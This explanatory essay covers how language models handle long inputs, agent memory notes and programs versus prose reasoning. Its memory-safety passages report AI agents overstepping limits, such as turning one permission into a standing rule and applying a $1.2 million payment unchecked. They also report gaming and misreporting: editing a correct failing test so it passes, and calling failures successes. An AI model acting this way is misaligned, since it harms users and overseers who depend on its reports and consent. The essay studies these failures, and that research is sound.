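Models often become less accurate as their input grows, even when all of it fits in the context window. Researchers call this context rot. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. GLM 4.5 Air's accuracy fell from 92% to 72% on the longer input, and the rate at which it invented answers about things missing from the documents rose from 3% to 12%. This drop in accuracy was unusually large, but two related models also lost 7 and 10 percentage points.

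Models have quickly become better at finding passages in long texts. One test hides eight similar passages in a text and asks for a particular one. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) listed scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at a million tokens. Later that year, the programmer Simon Willison reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on OpenAI's eight-passage test with inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. Models still have trouble with harder questions. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well on the easier tasks with 128,000 tokens of input, but all did much worse as the tasks became harder.

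How well a model handles a long input also depends on how much of the input it needs for the answer. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) compares three kinds of task. Finding one phrase depends on a single passage, however long the input is. OOLONG gives the model a long list of general-knowledge questions from many users and asks, for example, whether more of them call for a number or for a definition, so the answer depends on nearly every line. OOLONG-Pairs asks for every pair of users who meet some condition, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of users. GPT-5, whose context window holds 272,000 tokens, was good at finding a phrase, but it scored 44% on OOLONG with 131,000 tokens and almost zero on OOLONG-Pairs with only 32,000.

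For simple look-ups, irrelevant text may do little harm. Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid sentences such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in filler and asked small models for the code. The share of attention that goes to the right sentence is

a* = e<sup>s*</sup> / (e<sup>s*</sup> + Σ e<sup>s<sub>j</sub></sup>)

where s* is the model's attention score for that sentence and the s<sub>j</sub> are its scores for everything else. Suppose the right sentence contributes 1,000 to the bottom of the fraction. If 30,000 neutral tokens contribute 0.01 each, they add 300, and the sentence keeps 77% of the attention. A single rival sentence with the same score as the right one would cut its share to 43%.

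In the experiment, one model was at least 96% accurate with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler. Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the filler consisted of similar sentences, some of which gave other codes for the river. But nothing in the text showed which code was right, so a careful person would also have had to guess. The experiment shows that neutral filler reduces accuracy only slightly in a simple look-up, at least for models this small, but it is weaker evidence of how well they read.

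### The algorithm line by line

The recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues put the input in a Python programming environment, where a model can run code a few lines at a time and see the results. The algorithm works like this:

1. Start the environment and store the input there as a variable. None of it goes into the model's context window yet.
2. Add a function that sends text to another copy of the model and returns the reply.
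3. Begin the model's history with a short description of the input, such as its length, its first few words and how to get at the rest.
4. Show the history to the model, which writes some code.
5. Run the code. It can search the input, cut it up, send pieces to other copies, and store the results in new variables.
6. Add the code to the history, along with the length and the beginning of whatever it printed.
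7. If the code has set a variable called Final, return its contents as the answer. Otherwise go back to line 4.

Line 6 keeps the window from filling up. If each turn adds at most 2,000 tokens, a window of 272,000 has room for 136 turns, and the model can make any number of calls in each turn. The calls in line 2 happen inside the code, so a loop of three or four lines can send a thousand documents to a thousand copies. A model that had to write out every request itself would soon run out of room. Line 7 allows an answer to be longer than the model could write in one go. In one run, the program assembled a list of 10,731 pairs.

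As in Christiano's meta-execution, the main model handles text it has not read, but here each copy it calls can read hundreds of thousands of characters. In the experiments with GPT-5, the calls went to a different, cheaper model, GPT-5-mini.

### One question and 8.3 million tokens

BrowseComp-Plus is a test that requires a model to combine clues from several documents. In one example, the model had 1,000 documents with 8.3 million tokens in all, about 30 times GPT-5's window. The question described a vegetable stew made with fish and a salty condiment, and a town festival named after the stew. It asked who had won the beauty pageant at the thirteenth festival. The run had three steps:

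1. GPT-5 wrote a program that looked for keywords in all the documents and printed some of the text around the first few matches. Some keywords, such as "beauty pageant", came from the question. Others did not, including "dinengdeng", a Filipino stew, and "Agoo", a town in the Philippines. The search took about a sixth of a second.
2. One of the matches looked promising, so GPT-5 sent the passage to another model along with the question. The reply named a likely winner.
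3. GPT-5 had the article checked again for the year, the anniversary and the winner's full name. A last call removed the middle name, and GPT-5 returned the correct answer.

The run cost about eight cents. No model read the other 999 documents, apart from the snippets that the search printed. GPT-5 had the right dish and town among its keywords before it had seen any of the text, so the result depended heavily on what it had learned in training. A model that had never come across dinengdeng would have had to start from the words of the question.

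### Accuracy and cost

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, the fourth of which was answering multiple-choice questions about large codebases. The table gives GPT-5's score out of 100 and, where they reported it, the average cost per question.

| Method | Code questions (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus (6 to 11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
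|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the input in its window | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Reading in order and summarising when the window fills | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the input in its window | 18.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| OpenCode with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive language model, no self-calls | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
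| Recursive language model, one level of self-calls | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Recursive language model, three levels | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

The BrowseComp-Plus scores of zero occurred only because the documents did not fit in the window. Moving the input from the window to a file raised OpenCode's OOLONG score from 32 to 52, although the whole list would have fitted in the window. With the file, OpenCode also did about as well as the recursive models on code questions and BrowseComp-Plus. The recursive models had a very large lead only on OOLONG-Pairs.

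A typical recursive run cost less than giving GPT-5 the whole input, but a few very long runs made the average cost higher. Self-calls also require a model that programs reliably. Qwen3-Coder, an open model that made more coding errors, scored 66 on the code questions without self-calls and 44 with three levels of them.

### Choosing among eight programs

A follow-up from Apple asked whether the self-calls were really responsible for the gains. Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, had a model attempt each question eight times, writing a different program each time, and then chose one of the attempts. The choice relies on three signs of how sure the model is:

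- **Agreement.** Only attempts that gave the most common answer stay in the running.
- **Stated confidence.** At every step the model rates its confidence from 0 to 100. The method divides each rating by 100, takes the logarithm and adds up the results, so doubtful steps make the total more negative.
- **Length.** The method counts the tokens that the model wrote, because models tend to write more when they are unsure.

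The score is the confidence total multiplied by the length, and the attempt with the score closest to zero wins. Suppose three attempts date an event to 1987, three date it to 1989, and the other two match no other attempt. The best attempt for 1987 has four steps at 95% confidence and 3,000 tokens, so it scores 4 × ln(0.95) × 3,000, or about −616. The best for 1989 has four steps at 80% confidence and 2,500 tokens, so it scores about −2,231, and the method chooses 1987.

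When one answer is clearly the most common, all the remaining attempts agree on it, so the score can't change the answer. The score matters only in ties like this one, which happen easily with eight attempts at a hard question. It also has a weakness, because an attempt with a stated confidence of 100% at every step scores zero, the best possible result, however long it is.

With GPT-5, the percentages of correct answers were:

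| Method | Code questions | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program, with self-calls | 59.5 | 86.0 | 53.0 |
| One program, no self-calls | 65.2 | 89.7 | 50.5 |
| Chosen from eight, with self-calls | 68.9 | 92.4 | 65.5 |
| Chosen from eight, no self-calls | 74.1 | 94.6 | 60.7 |

Self-calls made GPT-5 worse on two of the three tests. They helped Qwen3-Coder on all three, but by less than ten points, whereas the program itself had raised that model's score on the code questions from 20 to 54. Choosing from eight attempts helped both models on every test. The attempts ran in parallel, so they took little extra time, but they required far more computation than a single attempt.

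The exact figures are uncertain. GPT-5 without self-calls scored 36.0% on OOLONG for Zhang and colleagues but 50.5% in the follow-up by Alizadeh and colleagues, and the test has only 50 questions. The follow-up also left out OOLONG-Pairs, where self-calls had helped most.

### When every line counts

Belcak and colleagues give further evidence that search alone is often enough. Their models read stored files with ordinary command-line tools and restarted from a summary when the context reached a set limit. On seven tests with long inputs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 1.0 and 30.9 percentage points higher this way than when it received the whole input. Claude Opus 4.5's results ranged from 0.4 points lower to 40.0 points higher. Some inputs were too long for its 200,000-token window, which may explain part of the largest gains. Belcak and colleagues estimate that the method cut costs by more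 than three quarters.

On two of the tests, they also compared the length of the documents with the amount of text that passed through the model's context. That amount hardly grew as the documents got longer, so most answers probably depended on only a few passages. Given Turing's argument, Belcak and colleagues were not surprised that short contexts were enough, but the argument does not limit how long the work takes. If an answer depends on every line, every line has to be read, and dividing up the reading becomes more useful.

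*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes a model with 35 billion parameters, trained to work through documents with agents that each see at most 8,000 tokens. On OOLONG's synthetic tasks, it did worse than GPT-5.4 with short documents but matched it once they exceeded 40,000 tokens, even though GPT-5.4 received each document whole. The trained model had more trouble finding the most common words in a long text, because it threw away too much information when it combined results. For example, if each agent reports only the ten most common words in its part, a word that comes eleventh in every part is lost, even if it is one of the most common overall.

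### A person in an archive

The documents in the festival example contain roughly 6.2 million words. At four words a second, a person would need about 430 hours to read them, or eleven working weeks. Historians with that much material read only part of it. They start from the catalogue, skim, take notes, and perhaps send an assistant through the less promising boxes.

In the 1990s, Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card developed information foraging theory to explain this behaviour, basing it on ecologists' models of how animals look for food. People judge where to look from cues such as titles and captions, which the theory calls information scent. They should leave a source once it yields less per minute than they could expect by moving on. Suppose each box of letters yields 10 useful letters in the first ten minutes, 16 by twenty minutes, 19 by thirty and 20 by forty. If the next box takes ten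 minutes to arrive, a reader finds the most useful letters per hour by spending twenty minutes on each box. If the next box takes forty minutes to arrive, thirty minutes per box is better.

GPT-5's search for the festival fits this picture quite well. It guessed which names to look up, skimmed the text around the matches, followed the most promising lead and delegated the close reading. The program's variables served as notes. Zhang and colleagues gave the models instructions with worked examples, so the models did not have to work all this out alone. Even examples unrelated to the task made GPT-5 better at dividing up OOLONG lists. A small model also improved after training on 1,000 records of a larger model, rather than a person, working this way.

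No person can search as fast as a program. A program can find every occurrence of any phrase in millions of words, while a printed index lists only the terms its compiler chose. Moving between documents takes almost no time, so by the foraging rule a reader should take only the best passage from each. But an exact search misses a letter that describes the stew without naming it, and a person leafing through the box might notice that letter.

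Qwen3-Coder made about 500 model calls on average for each OOLONG question it got right. Copies of one model would sort borderline cases more consistently than 500 human assistants would, but they are also more likely to share a mistake, so checking with a second copy is less reliable than checking with a second person.

The program can also build an answer from passages that no reader saw together. In one OOLONG-Pairs run, copies of Qwen3-Coder sorted 787 questions into categories, about 100 at a time. The program then found 131 users who met the condition and listed all 8,515 pairs of them, though no reader had compared any two users. Census offices do something similar when clerks code the forms and a machine produces the tables. This method works because each form or question can be sorted by itself. Alizadeh and colleagues found that self-calls were less useful for questions about documents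 and past conversations, where the meaning of one passage often depends on another, as with the shipping clause in the late-delivery contract.

### What a person could check

The method leaves a record of the code, the search terms, the passages sent to each copy and the replies, all of which a person can check. In the festival example, a checker can confirm the winner's name in a few minutes by reading one article. Confirming that an archive never mentions something is harder, because the checker has to think of wordings that the search would have missed. To check a count, a person can reread a random sample of the lines. If all the lines in a sample of a hundred were sorted correctly, the error rate is probably below 3%.

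The code can also show faults in a run that ends with a correct answer. In one successful OOLONG run, Qwen3-Coder wrote a loop that counted only the first 1,000 of 3,182 questions, although the task forbade estimates. In the run with 8,515 pairs, it built and stored the list, repeated the work five times, and then wrote out a different, incorrect answer from memory. A person could have noticed this by comparing the answer with the stored list, without rereading any of the 787 questions.

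## Agents that store notes and look them up later

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a browser or a command line. It needs a memory scaffold to keep anything from one session to the next. The simplest is a single file that the agent edits as it works and that software loads at the start of every session. Larger scaffolds hold thousands of notes and fetch the few that best match the current request, or keep raw records of old sessions for the agent to search.

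### Finding one page among many

In *The Library Theorem*, Mainen (2026) works out what it costs to find a note. Suppose the store has N pages in no particular order and the agent can read only one at a time. The item it wants is equally likely to be on any page, so the average number of reads is

(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2

or 25.5 reads for 50 pages. Now suppose that the store has an index, and that each index page has room for b entries, which point either to pages of notes or to further index pages. Every index page the agent reads divides the remaining possibilities by b. The search therefore takes log<sub>b</sub> N index reads, rounded up, and one more for the note itself. If b is 100, finding one page in a million takes four reads instead of about 500,000.

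An index saves an agent more reading as its notes grow. An agent that writes one page and looks up one page at every step would read about 250,000 pages over 1,000 steps without an index, and at most about 2,900 with one. However, the theorem assumes a good index, and Mainen did not test whether models can build one.

The experiments used ready-made indexes. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, had to find the four-letter string paired with a four-digit key in a store with ten items per page. In some runs the pages were in random order. In others they were sorted by key, with or without a table of contents giving the range of keys on each page. A final version had a table of contents with the ranges shuffled. The results table gives the median number of pages read, with accuracy in brackets.

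| Arrangement | 50 items | 100 items | 200 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsorted | 3 (100%) | 6 (100%) | 9 (98%) | 21 (94%) |
| Sorted, no index | 4 (100%) | 5 (100%) | 7 (100%) | 21 (97%) |
| Sorted, with index | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 1 (94%) | 1 (94%) |
| Shuffled index | 3 (94%) | 6 (88%) | 11 (74%) | 15.5 (58%) |

With 500 items on 50 pages, sorting did not reduce the number of pages GPT-4o-mini read. Opening the middle page and ruling out half the remaining pages each time takes at most six reads, but the model lost track of which pages it had ruled out and went back to reading nearly in order. The shuffled index was worse than no index because it sent the model to the wrong page. Accuracy fell to 58%, compared with 94% for the unsorted store.

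The newer GPT-5.4 could do the halving by itself. With 500 items, it read a median of five sorted pages without an index and one page with an index, and it always answered correctly. These counts exclude reading the index, so the actual difference was about five lookups versus two. The difference would grow in a larger store.

### Answering without opening the notebook

Mainen then filled the store with English headwords and a one-sentence fact about each, on subjects the model knew from its training, such as acetylene. This time the index had two levels, a list of sections and a list of the pages in each section. GPT-4o-mini got 90% right with 100 entries, but only 27% with 200 and 43% with 500. In 22 of the 30 trials with 200 entries, it used all 100,000 tokens it was allowed, and the median number of pages it opened was zero. The same kind of index worked every time when the entries were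 plain numbers.

According to Mainen, the model recognised the subject and kept generating plausible answers from what it had learned instead of looking them up. That can't be the whole explanation, because a one-level index to the same entries gave 100% accuracy with 200 entries and 90% with 500. Familiar material seems to have seriously reduced accuracy only when the lookup took an extra step. Mainen did not repeat this part with GPT-5.4. The suggested remedy is to have the model build the index, which requires understanding, and have an ordinary program follow it.

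People also skip checking their notes. A cook who has made a dish fifty times works from memory and misses the correction pencilled into the recipe. Otto, the man with the notebook in Clark and Chalmers's example, avoids this mistake because he can't remember the museum's address and has to look it up. A language model lacks this protection because it can always write a fluent answer, even when it doesn't know the address.

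A model's prior knowledge can also leak into the notes it writes. In one *StaleBench* (2026) test, GLM-4.6 kept notes on a stream of facts that covered a fixed period. About a quarter of the top-ranked notes named a year after 2020, beyond the end of that period. One listed a team that the cyclist Peter Sagan did join later, but the stream never mentioned it. Answers based on GLM-4.6's notes were right 61% of the time, compared with 83% for a smaller model's notes. Answers had to be correct for the fixed period, so a true but later fact counted as an error.

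### Notes on 500 working sessions

Notes clearly helped in a benchmark closer to office work. For *LongMemEval-V2*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working on customised websites, including an online shop, a forum and a workplace administration system. People then wrote 451 questions that an experienced colleague should be able to answer, on topics such as page layouts, the steps of common tasks and pitfalls for newcomers. In the larger version of the test, each question comes with a history of about 500 sessions, or 115 million tokens. A memory system selects up to 200,000 tokens of evidence from this history, and a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, uses them to answer the question.

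| Evidence for the answering model | About 100 sessions | About 500 sessions | Time to gather it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | none |
| Excerpts from the records | 42.8% | 38.1% | 0.1 seconds |
| Excerpts and notes on each session | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.2 to 0.3 seconds |
| A coding agent's search of the stored files | 69.9% | 68.7% | about 3 minutes |
| The same, with instructions and a guide to the files | 74.9% | 70.1% | about 2 minutes |

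The score without evidence is low partly because the researchers kept only questions that at least two of four leading models got wrong. The comparison between excerpts with and without notes doesn't depend on that choice. In the smaller version, notes raised the score on questions about traps from 20.7% to 41.4%, but added only about five points on questions about what a page looks like. This makes sense because a note can state a lesson scattered over many pages of a record, while answering a question about a button requires the page that shows it.

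The agents that did best searched the raw files, much as the programs in the previous section searched an archive. Keeping raw records means nobody has to guess in advance what will matter. Nearly half the sessions in the original collection were failures, and many of the questions could be answered only from those sessions.

### Notes that reach the reader and change nothing

An agent can fail to retrieve a fact it needs even when its scaffold has stored it. *Recall or Recheck?* (2026) tested agents operating mobile apps. Most storage systems kept over 90% of the records the tasks required, but the agents recovered only about half of them.

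Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, measure a note by the mistakes it saves. In their example, a joint release called Verbena can go ahead only if a project called Quince is finished and another, Rue, has a valid audit receipt. Each condition holds half the time. A wrong decision costs 1/4 for Quince, 1/4 for Rue and 1/2 for Verbena. A reader with no notes can do no better than assume that nothing is ready, and Verbena really is ready a quarter of the time, so the average cost is

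1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8

A note on Quince alone lets a good reader reduce the cost from 3/8 to 1/4, so the note is worth 1/8. A reader that returns to the default plan whenever either fact is missing still has a cost of 3/8, so the note is worth nothing to that reader, even though it is correct and relevant.

Agents can lose track of facts even within one task. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe agents that identify a requirement early and later violate it while fixing something else. In one simulated airline case, a customer claimed Gold status, the records listed an ordinary member, and the agent paid Gold compensation anyway. The researchers added a second model that takes notes on the work and interrupts with a reminder when one seems necessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 32 of 85 command-line tasks without the second model and 39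 when Claude Opus 4.6 filled that role.

It is less clear that the notes caused the improvement. On 278 customer-service tasks, Sonnet alone succeeded 55.0% of the time. Showing it all the notes at every step raised this to 58.6%, and showing it selected reminders raised it to 61.2%. But Sonnet also reached 60.8% when Opus gave it advice without keeping any notes, so much of the gain may have come from the stronger model's advice. The notes made more difference when the airline, retail and telecom groups were weighted equally, with success rates of 64.3% with notes and 61.0% without.

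### A small permission that became a standing rule

Notes can cause harm even when they record real events. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had models do minor chores for a developer, such as deleting a to-do file or revoking an unused access token. When the model stopped to ask for confirmation, the user told it not to bother asking. The model finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. Twenty chores and six wordings of the user's reply gave 120 sessions per model. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session and set a task with much more at stake.

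In one example, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete some benchmark results and answered its question with "Go ahead, no need to check with me." The model wrote in its notes that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Later it had to apply the settings for a month-end payment run, which would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The model applied the settings without comment in all ten runs with the note, whereas in ten runs without the note it never applied them without checking.

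A judge model used a five-level scale to compare the permission expressed in 599 notes by five Claude models with the permission given in the instructions behind them. The scale ran from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. The judge rated 93% of the notes as broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average.

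The next table shows how often each model went ahead without asking the user, averaged over 100 everyday and 100 coding tasks where it should have asked. The third column covers sessions that loaded the full transcript of the original chore instead of the note.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
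| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

The transcripts contain exactly what the user said, so the unsafe actions they caused must come from how the models read them. Better wording of the notes would not solve the problem either. In one comparison, narrower notes still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. GPT-5.6 wrote a standing rule in only 15% of its notes, compared with 69 to 94% for the Claude models, and its unsafe actions still increased. A person can read a whole file of such notes in a minute and still not know how the model will act on them.

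Models also apply notes about procedures to cases they don't fit. In another experiment, models spent ten sessions updating outdated software tests for correct code. They were then given broken code and a test that correctly failed. In 82% of runs with its notes, Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault. It did so in 3% of runs without memory and in fewer than 1% with transcripts of the same ten sessions. One of the faults gave administrator rights to any unknown user. Requests for kindness had a similar effect on marking. After a student who had failed an exam asked for sympathy, Opus 4.7's notes led it to approve a solution that reduced 66/1326 to 12/221, when the correct fraction is 11/221.

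Liang and colleagues suggest that each note should record the occasion and who gave the permission, and that an agent should ask again before a remembered preference leads to something irreversible, but they did not test any remedy. Adding unrelated facts about the user to the same file made no reliable difference. The researchers chose later tasks that the notes should not have covered, so the percentages do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

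### Notes that were true when written

Turing's forgetful computer could rely on its notes because nothing on the tape changed between sittings, but the world may have changed by the time an agent returns to its notes. *MoM* (2026) gives the example of a runner who tells an assistant that their best time for five kilometres is 27:12, and later mentions wanting to beat a best of 25:50. When asked for the runner's best time, a typical scaffold retrieves 27:12 because the older sentence looks more like an answer to the question.

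Outdated notes can leave an agent worse off than no notes. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an agent that had to choose the right tool for each of 160 tasks and kept notes on what had worked. For a stretch of 40 tasks, the right choice reversed without warning. On those 40, the agent succeeded 21% of the time if it kept every note, 31% with no memory, and 95% if it withdrew notes that had stopped working.

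Zhou and colleagues also give a condition for when this happens. Keeping everything does more harm than good if

(chance of retrieving an outdated note) × (chance of following it) > benefit of the notes that still hold

An agent that retrieves the old note 80% of the time and follows it half of those times loses 40 percentage points, which the good notes have to offset. The system gives each note a score of (s + 1) / (s + f + 2), where s is the number of results that supported it and f the number that contradicted it, and withdraws the note when its score falls below 0.3. A note with 40 supporting results would need 95 contradicting ones to fall that far, so the system also withdraws a note when about two thirds of its recent results contradict it.

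This simulation used a fixed program in place of the language model, so the 21% and 31% measure a way of keeping notes, and a real model might notice the change earlier or later than the program did. Zhou and colleagues tested a real model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, on questions about facts that had been updated. It got 58% right with every note kept and 89% when the new fact replaced the old one, but they gave no score without memory. On questions that required a chain of several facts, it scored only 4% with notes withdrawn and 8% with all of them kept.

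*Experience Rot* (2026) reports a similar effect in six real models. The agents used a tool successfully, stored what had worked, and then encountered a version of the tool that had changed without notice. They stopped checking their results and reported failures as successes. When the documentation was incomplete, they did worse than agents with no experience of the tool. This can do serious harm when an agent acts on a note instead of just quoting it. In an example from *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026), an agent finds its note on an identical earlier task, skips looking up the contact, and transfers money to a stranger.

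### Replacing old notes and checking them

*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) recommends overwriting notes about addresses, schedules and settings when the facts change. When a scaffold retrieves the old and new values together without dates, agents sometimes average them or pick the old one. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) also describes agents that act on an outdated memory even when the current request contains the correct information.

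Correcting one note can leave others wrong. Someone who moves house has to change both the address in their notebook and the note about which pharmacy is nearest. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested this with 462 questions. When the researchers corrected the original fact but left a conclusion drawn from it, accuracy was 90.7%. Removing the conclusion as well raised accuracy to 99.6%.

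Overwriting notes also loses information. In another *StaleBench* test, a model reviewed the five stored facts closest to each new one and decided which to keep, rewrite or delete. It deleted facts about unrelated people or things, and afterwards no version of 13% of the facts could be found. Within a single task, adding notes is often better than replacing them. *AMBER* (2026) compared the two methods in agents that use websites. When agents overwrote their notes, only 26% of runs still had a record of an error message two steps after it was stored, and fewer than 1% did after five. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, against 1.29 for agents that only added notes. As a compromise, *MoM* keeps one current value for each fact in view and files the old values with a record of where they came from, so that a mistaken update can be undone.

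If nothing tells the agent that the world has changed, its only protection is to check. In *Experience Rot*, checking the stored result worked reliably, but labelling notes with a version number or a pointer to the documentation did not. Checks take time and model calls, so it makes sense to save them for notes that could do damage if they were wrong. If there is a 1% chance that a stored account number is out of date, using it unchecked for a $500 payment puts $5 at risk on average, far more than a lookup is likely to cost. The same 1% hardly matters for a restaurant recommendation. An agent can also check a lesson before storing it. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) gives the model that writes the notes read-only access to the live system for this purpose, which improved later results and reduced repeated work. This can't protect a note from changes that happen after it is stored.

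### A reader with no recollection of writing the note

People make many of these mistakes in their own note-taking. They keep old phone numbers, correct a fact without correcting what they concluded from it, stop checking a routine that has always worked, and overgeneralise. Liang and colleagues compare agents' notes with human memory for the gist of an event, which can produce false memories of related things, and with fear that spreads from a dangerous situation to safe ones.

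But a person who reads their own note usually remembers something about when they wrote it. The developer's assistant would remember that "no need to check with me" was about some benchmark results. A model has only the sentence in the file. *The Memory Trap* gives a rough idea of how much this matters by comparing notes with transcripts, which supply the missing context. Transcripts cut Sonnet 4.6's unsafe actions from 80% to 33% and almost eliminated Sonnet 5's tampering with tests, but they made no difference to Opus 4.8's unsafe actions. Sonnet 4.6 also did equally badly with notes and transcripts when applying a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed. Missing context therefore explains only part of the harm. The rest comes from models applying what was said too widely even when they have the transcript.

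The closest human equivalent is a new employee working from a predecessor's handover notes. Relay's players were in that position and found it hard to trust code from strangers. A new employee might also hesitate over a $1.2 million payment, whatever the notes said about confirmation, but none of these studies tested this by giving the notes to people.

An agent has a complete record of every earlier session, which few human note-takers have. Each note could link to the conversation it came from, so that a later session could read about the circumstances in which the note was written. The agent would still have to follow the link, and GPT-4o-mini often failed to open a page even when its only task was to find it.

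## Prose working compared with code that a computer runs

When small models misused an index, Mainen's remedy was to have the model build it and an ordinary program follow it. Other reasoning can be divided the same way, with the model reading a problem and writing a program that a computer then runs. Models that search long documents already do this, mainly to decide what to read, but a program can also replace the chain of thought.

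### Programs in place of prose

In November 2022, two research groups proposed having models write their working as code for a computer to run. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. A model working in prose added 93 and 39 to get 132, then subtracted 132 and 6 from 200 and answered 62. The right answer is 74, because the returned loaves add to the stock. The model calculated correctly but misread the problem, so a program with the same formula would also have given 62.

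Running a program removes calculation errors, which were common at the time. On a standard set of school word problems, OpenAI's Codex model solved 65.6% in prose and 72.0% with programs. The researchers then replaced one number in each problem with a larger one of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to 23.1% in prose but only to 61.2% with programs. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the prose reasoning was nearly the same for the small and large numbers, so the errors were in the calculation.

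*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that prose is also a poor way to express repetition. Mistakes build up when a long run of additions is written out in prose, whereas a program can do any number of additions in a few lines. Programs scored about 12 percentage points higher than prose on average. Using a calculator to correct the sums in finished prose raised Codex's score on the school problems only from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% for programs.

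Gao and colleagues also tested whether the wording of a program helps the model that writes it. When they replaced meaningful names such as "money_left" with single letters, the score fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the score for prose. Adding comments that explained the letters raised it to 69.0%. Python ignores comments and runs a program the same way whatever its variables are called, so the words must have helped the model write the right program, which made the program a scratchpad as well as a set of instructions.

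### One problem solved both ways

Suppose a courier can carry 10 kg and has four parcels to choose from.

| Parcel | Weight | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kg | $30 |
| B | 5 kg | $24 |
| C | 5 kg | $23 |
| D | 3 kg | $12 |

Parcel A pays the most per kilogram, so it is tempting to start there. A solution in prose might go like this:

1. If the courier takes A, only 4 kg is left. D is the only other parcel that fits, and the total is $42.
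2. If the courier leaves A, the other three weigh 13 kg, so at least one of them must stay behind too.
3. D pays the least of the three. Without it, B and C weigh exactly 10 kg and pay $47.
4. The best choice is therefore B and C.

A program can simply try every selection:

```python
from itertools import combinations

parcels = {"A": (6, 30), "B": (5, 24), "C": (5, 23), "D": (3, 12)}
best = (0, ())
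for n in range(len(parcels) + 1):
    for chosen in combinations(parcels, n):
        weight = sum(parcels[p][0] for p in chosen)
        fee = sum(parcels[p][1] for p in chosen)
        if weight <= 10 and fee > best[0]:
            best = (fee, chosen)
print(best)
```

The model writes these lines, and Python works through the 16 possible selections and prints 47 with the letters B and C. As a middle course, the model can write the program and then work out in prose what it would print, but it has to add up the weights and fees of all 16 selections itself.

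With four parcels, any of these methods will do. Twenty parcels have 1,048,576 possible selections. The program needs only a longer list at the top, and an ordinary computer would finish in seconds. At 20 tokens per selection, the same search in prose would take about 21 million tokens, and a model that made one mistake per 10,000 selections would make about a hundred. Lin and Xu (2025) argue more generally in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that any limit on the length of a model's text rules out some methods in prose that would fit easily as programs, because the text of a loop stays short however often it runs.

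### Separating the notation from the machine

Programs differ from prose in two ways. Code is a stricter notation, which might help a model think clearly, and a computer carries out the steps. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the two by having a model simulate its own program, so that it had the notation but not the computer.

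The comparison used 40 tasks with answers that software could check, including arithmetic, sorting, finding routes and packing problems like the courier's. The tasks came in 1,113 versions of varying difficulty. Six models attempted each version three times with each method, and Python ran the same programs that the models had simulated.

| Method | Notation | Who carries out the steps | Correct |
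|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Ordinary language | The model | 17.21% |
| Simulated code | Python | The model | 17.37% |
| Executed code | Python | The computer | 48.84% |

Switching between prose and simulated code made no measurable difference. The gap was 0.15 percentage points before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to +0.61. Having the computer run the code added 31.47 points.

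Because the same programs were both simulated and executed, each attempt falls into one of four groups. The researchers report the two groups where the methods disagreed, and the other two can be calculated from the totals.

| | Python's answer right | Python's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model's simulation right | 15.76% | 1.61% |
| Model's simulation wrong | 33.08% | 49.55% |

When a program gave the right answer in Python, the model that wrote it simulated it incorrectly about two-thirds of the time. A simulation could in principle do better than Python if the model worked around a bug in the program, but this happened in at most 1.61% of attempts. In some of those, the model may have ignored the program and answered directly from the question.

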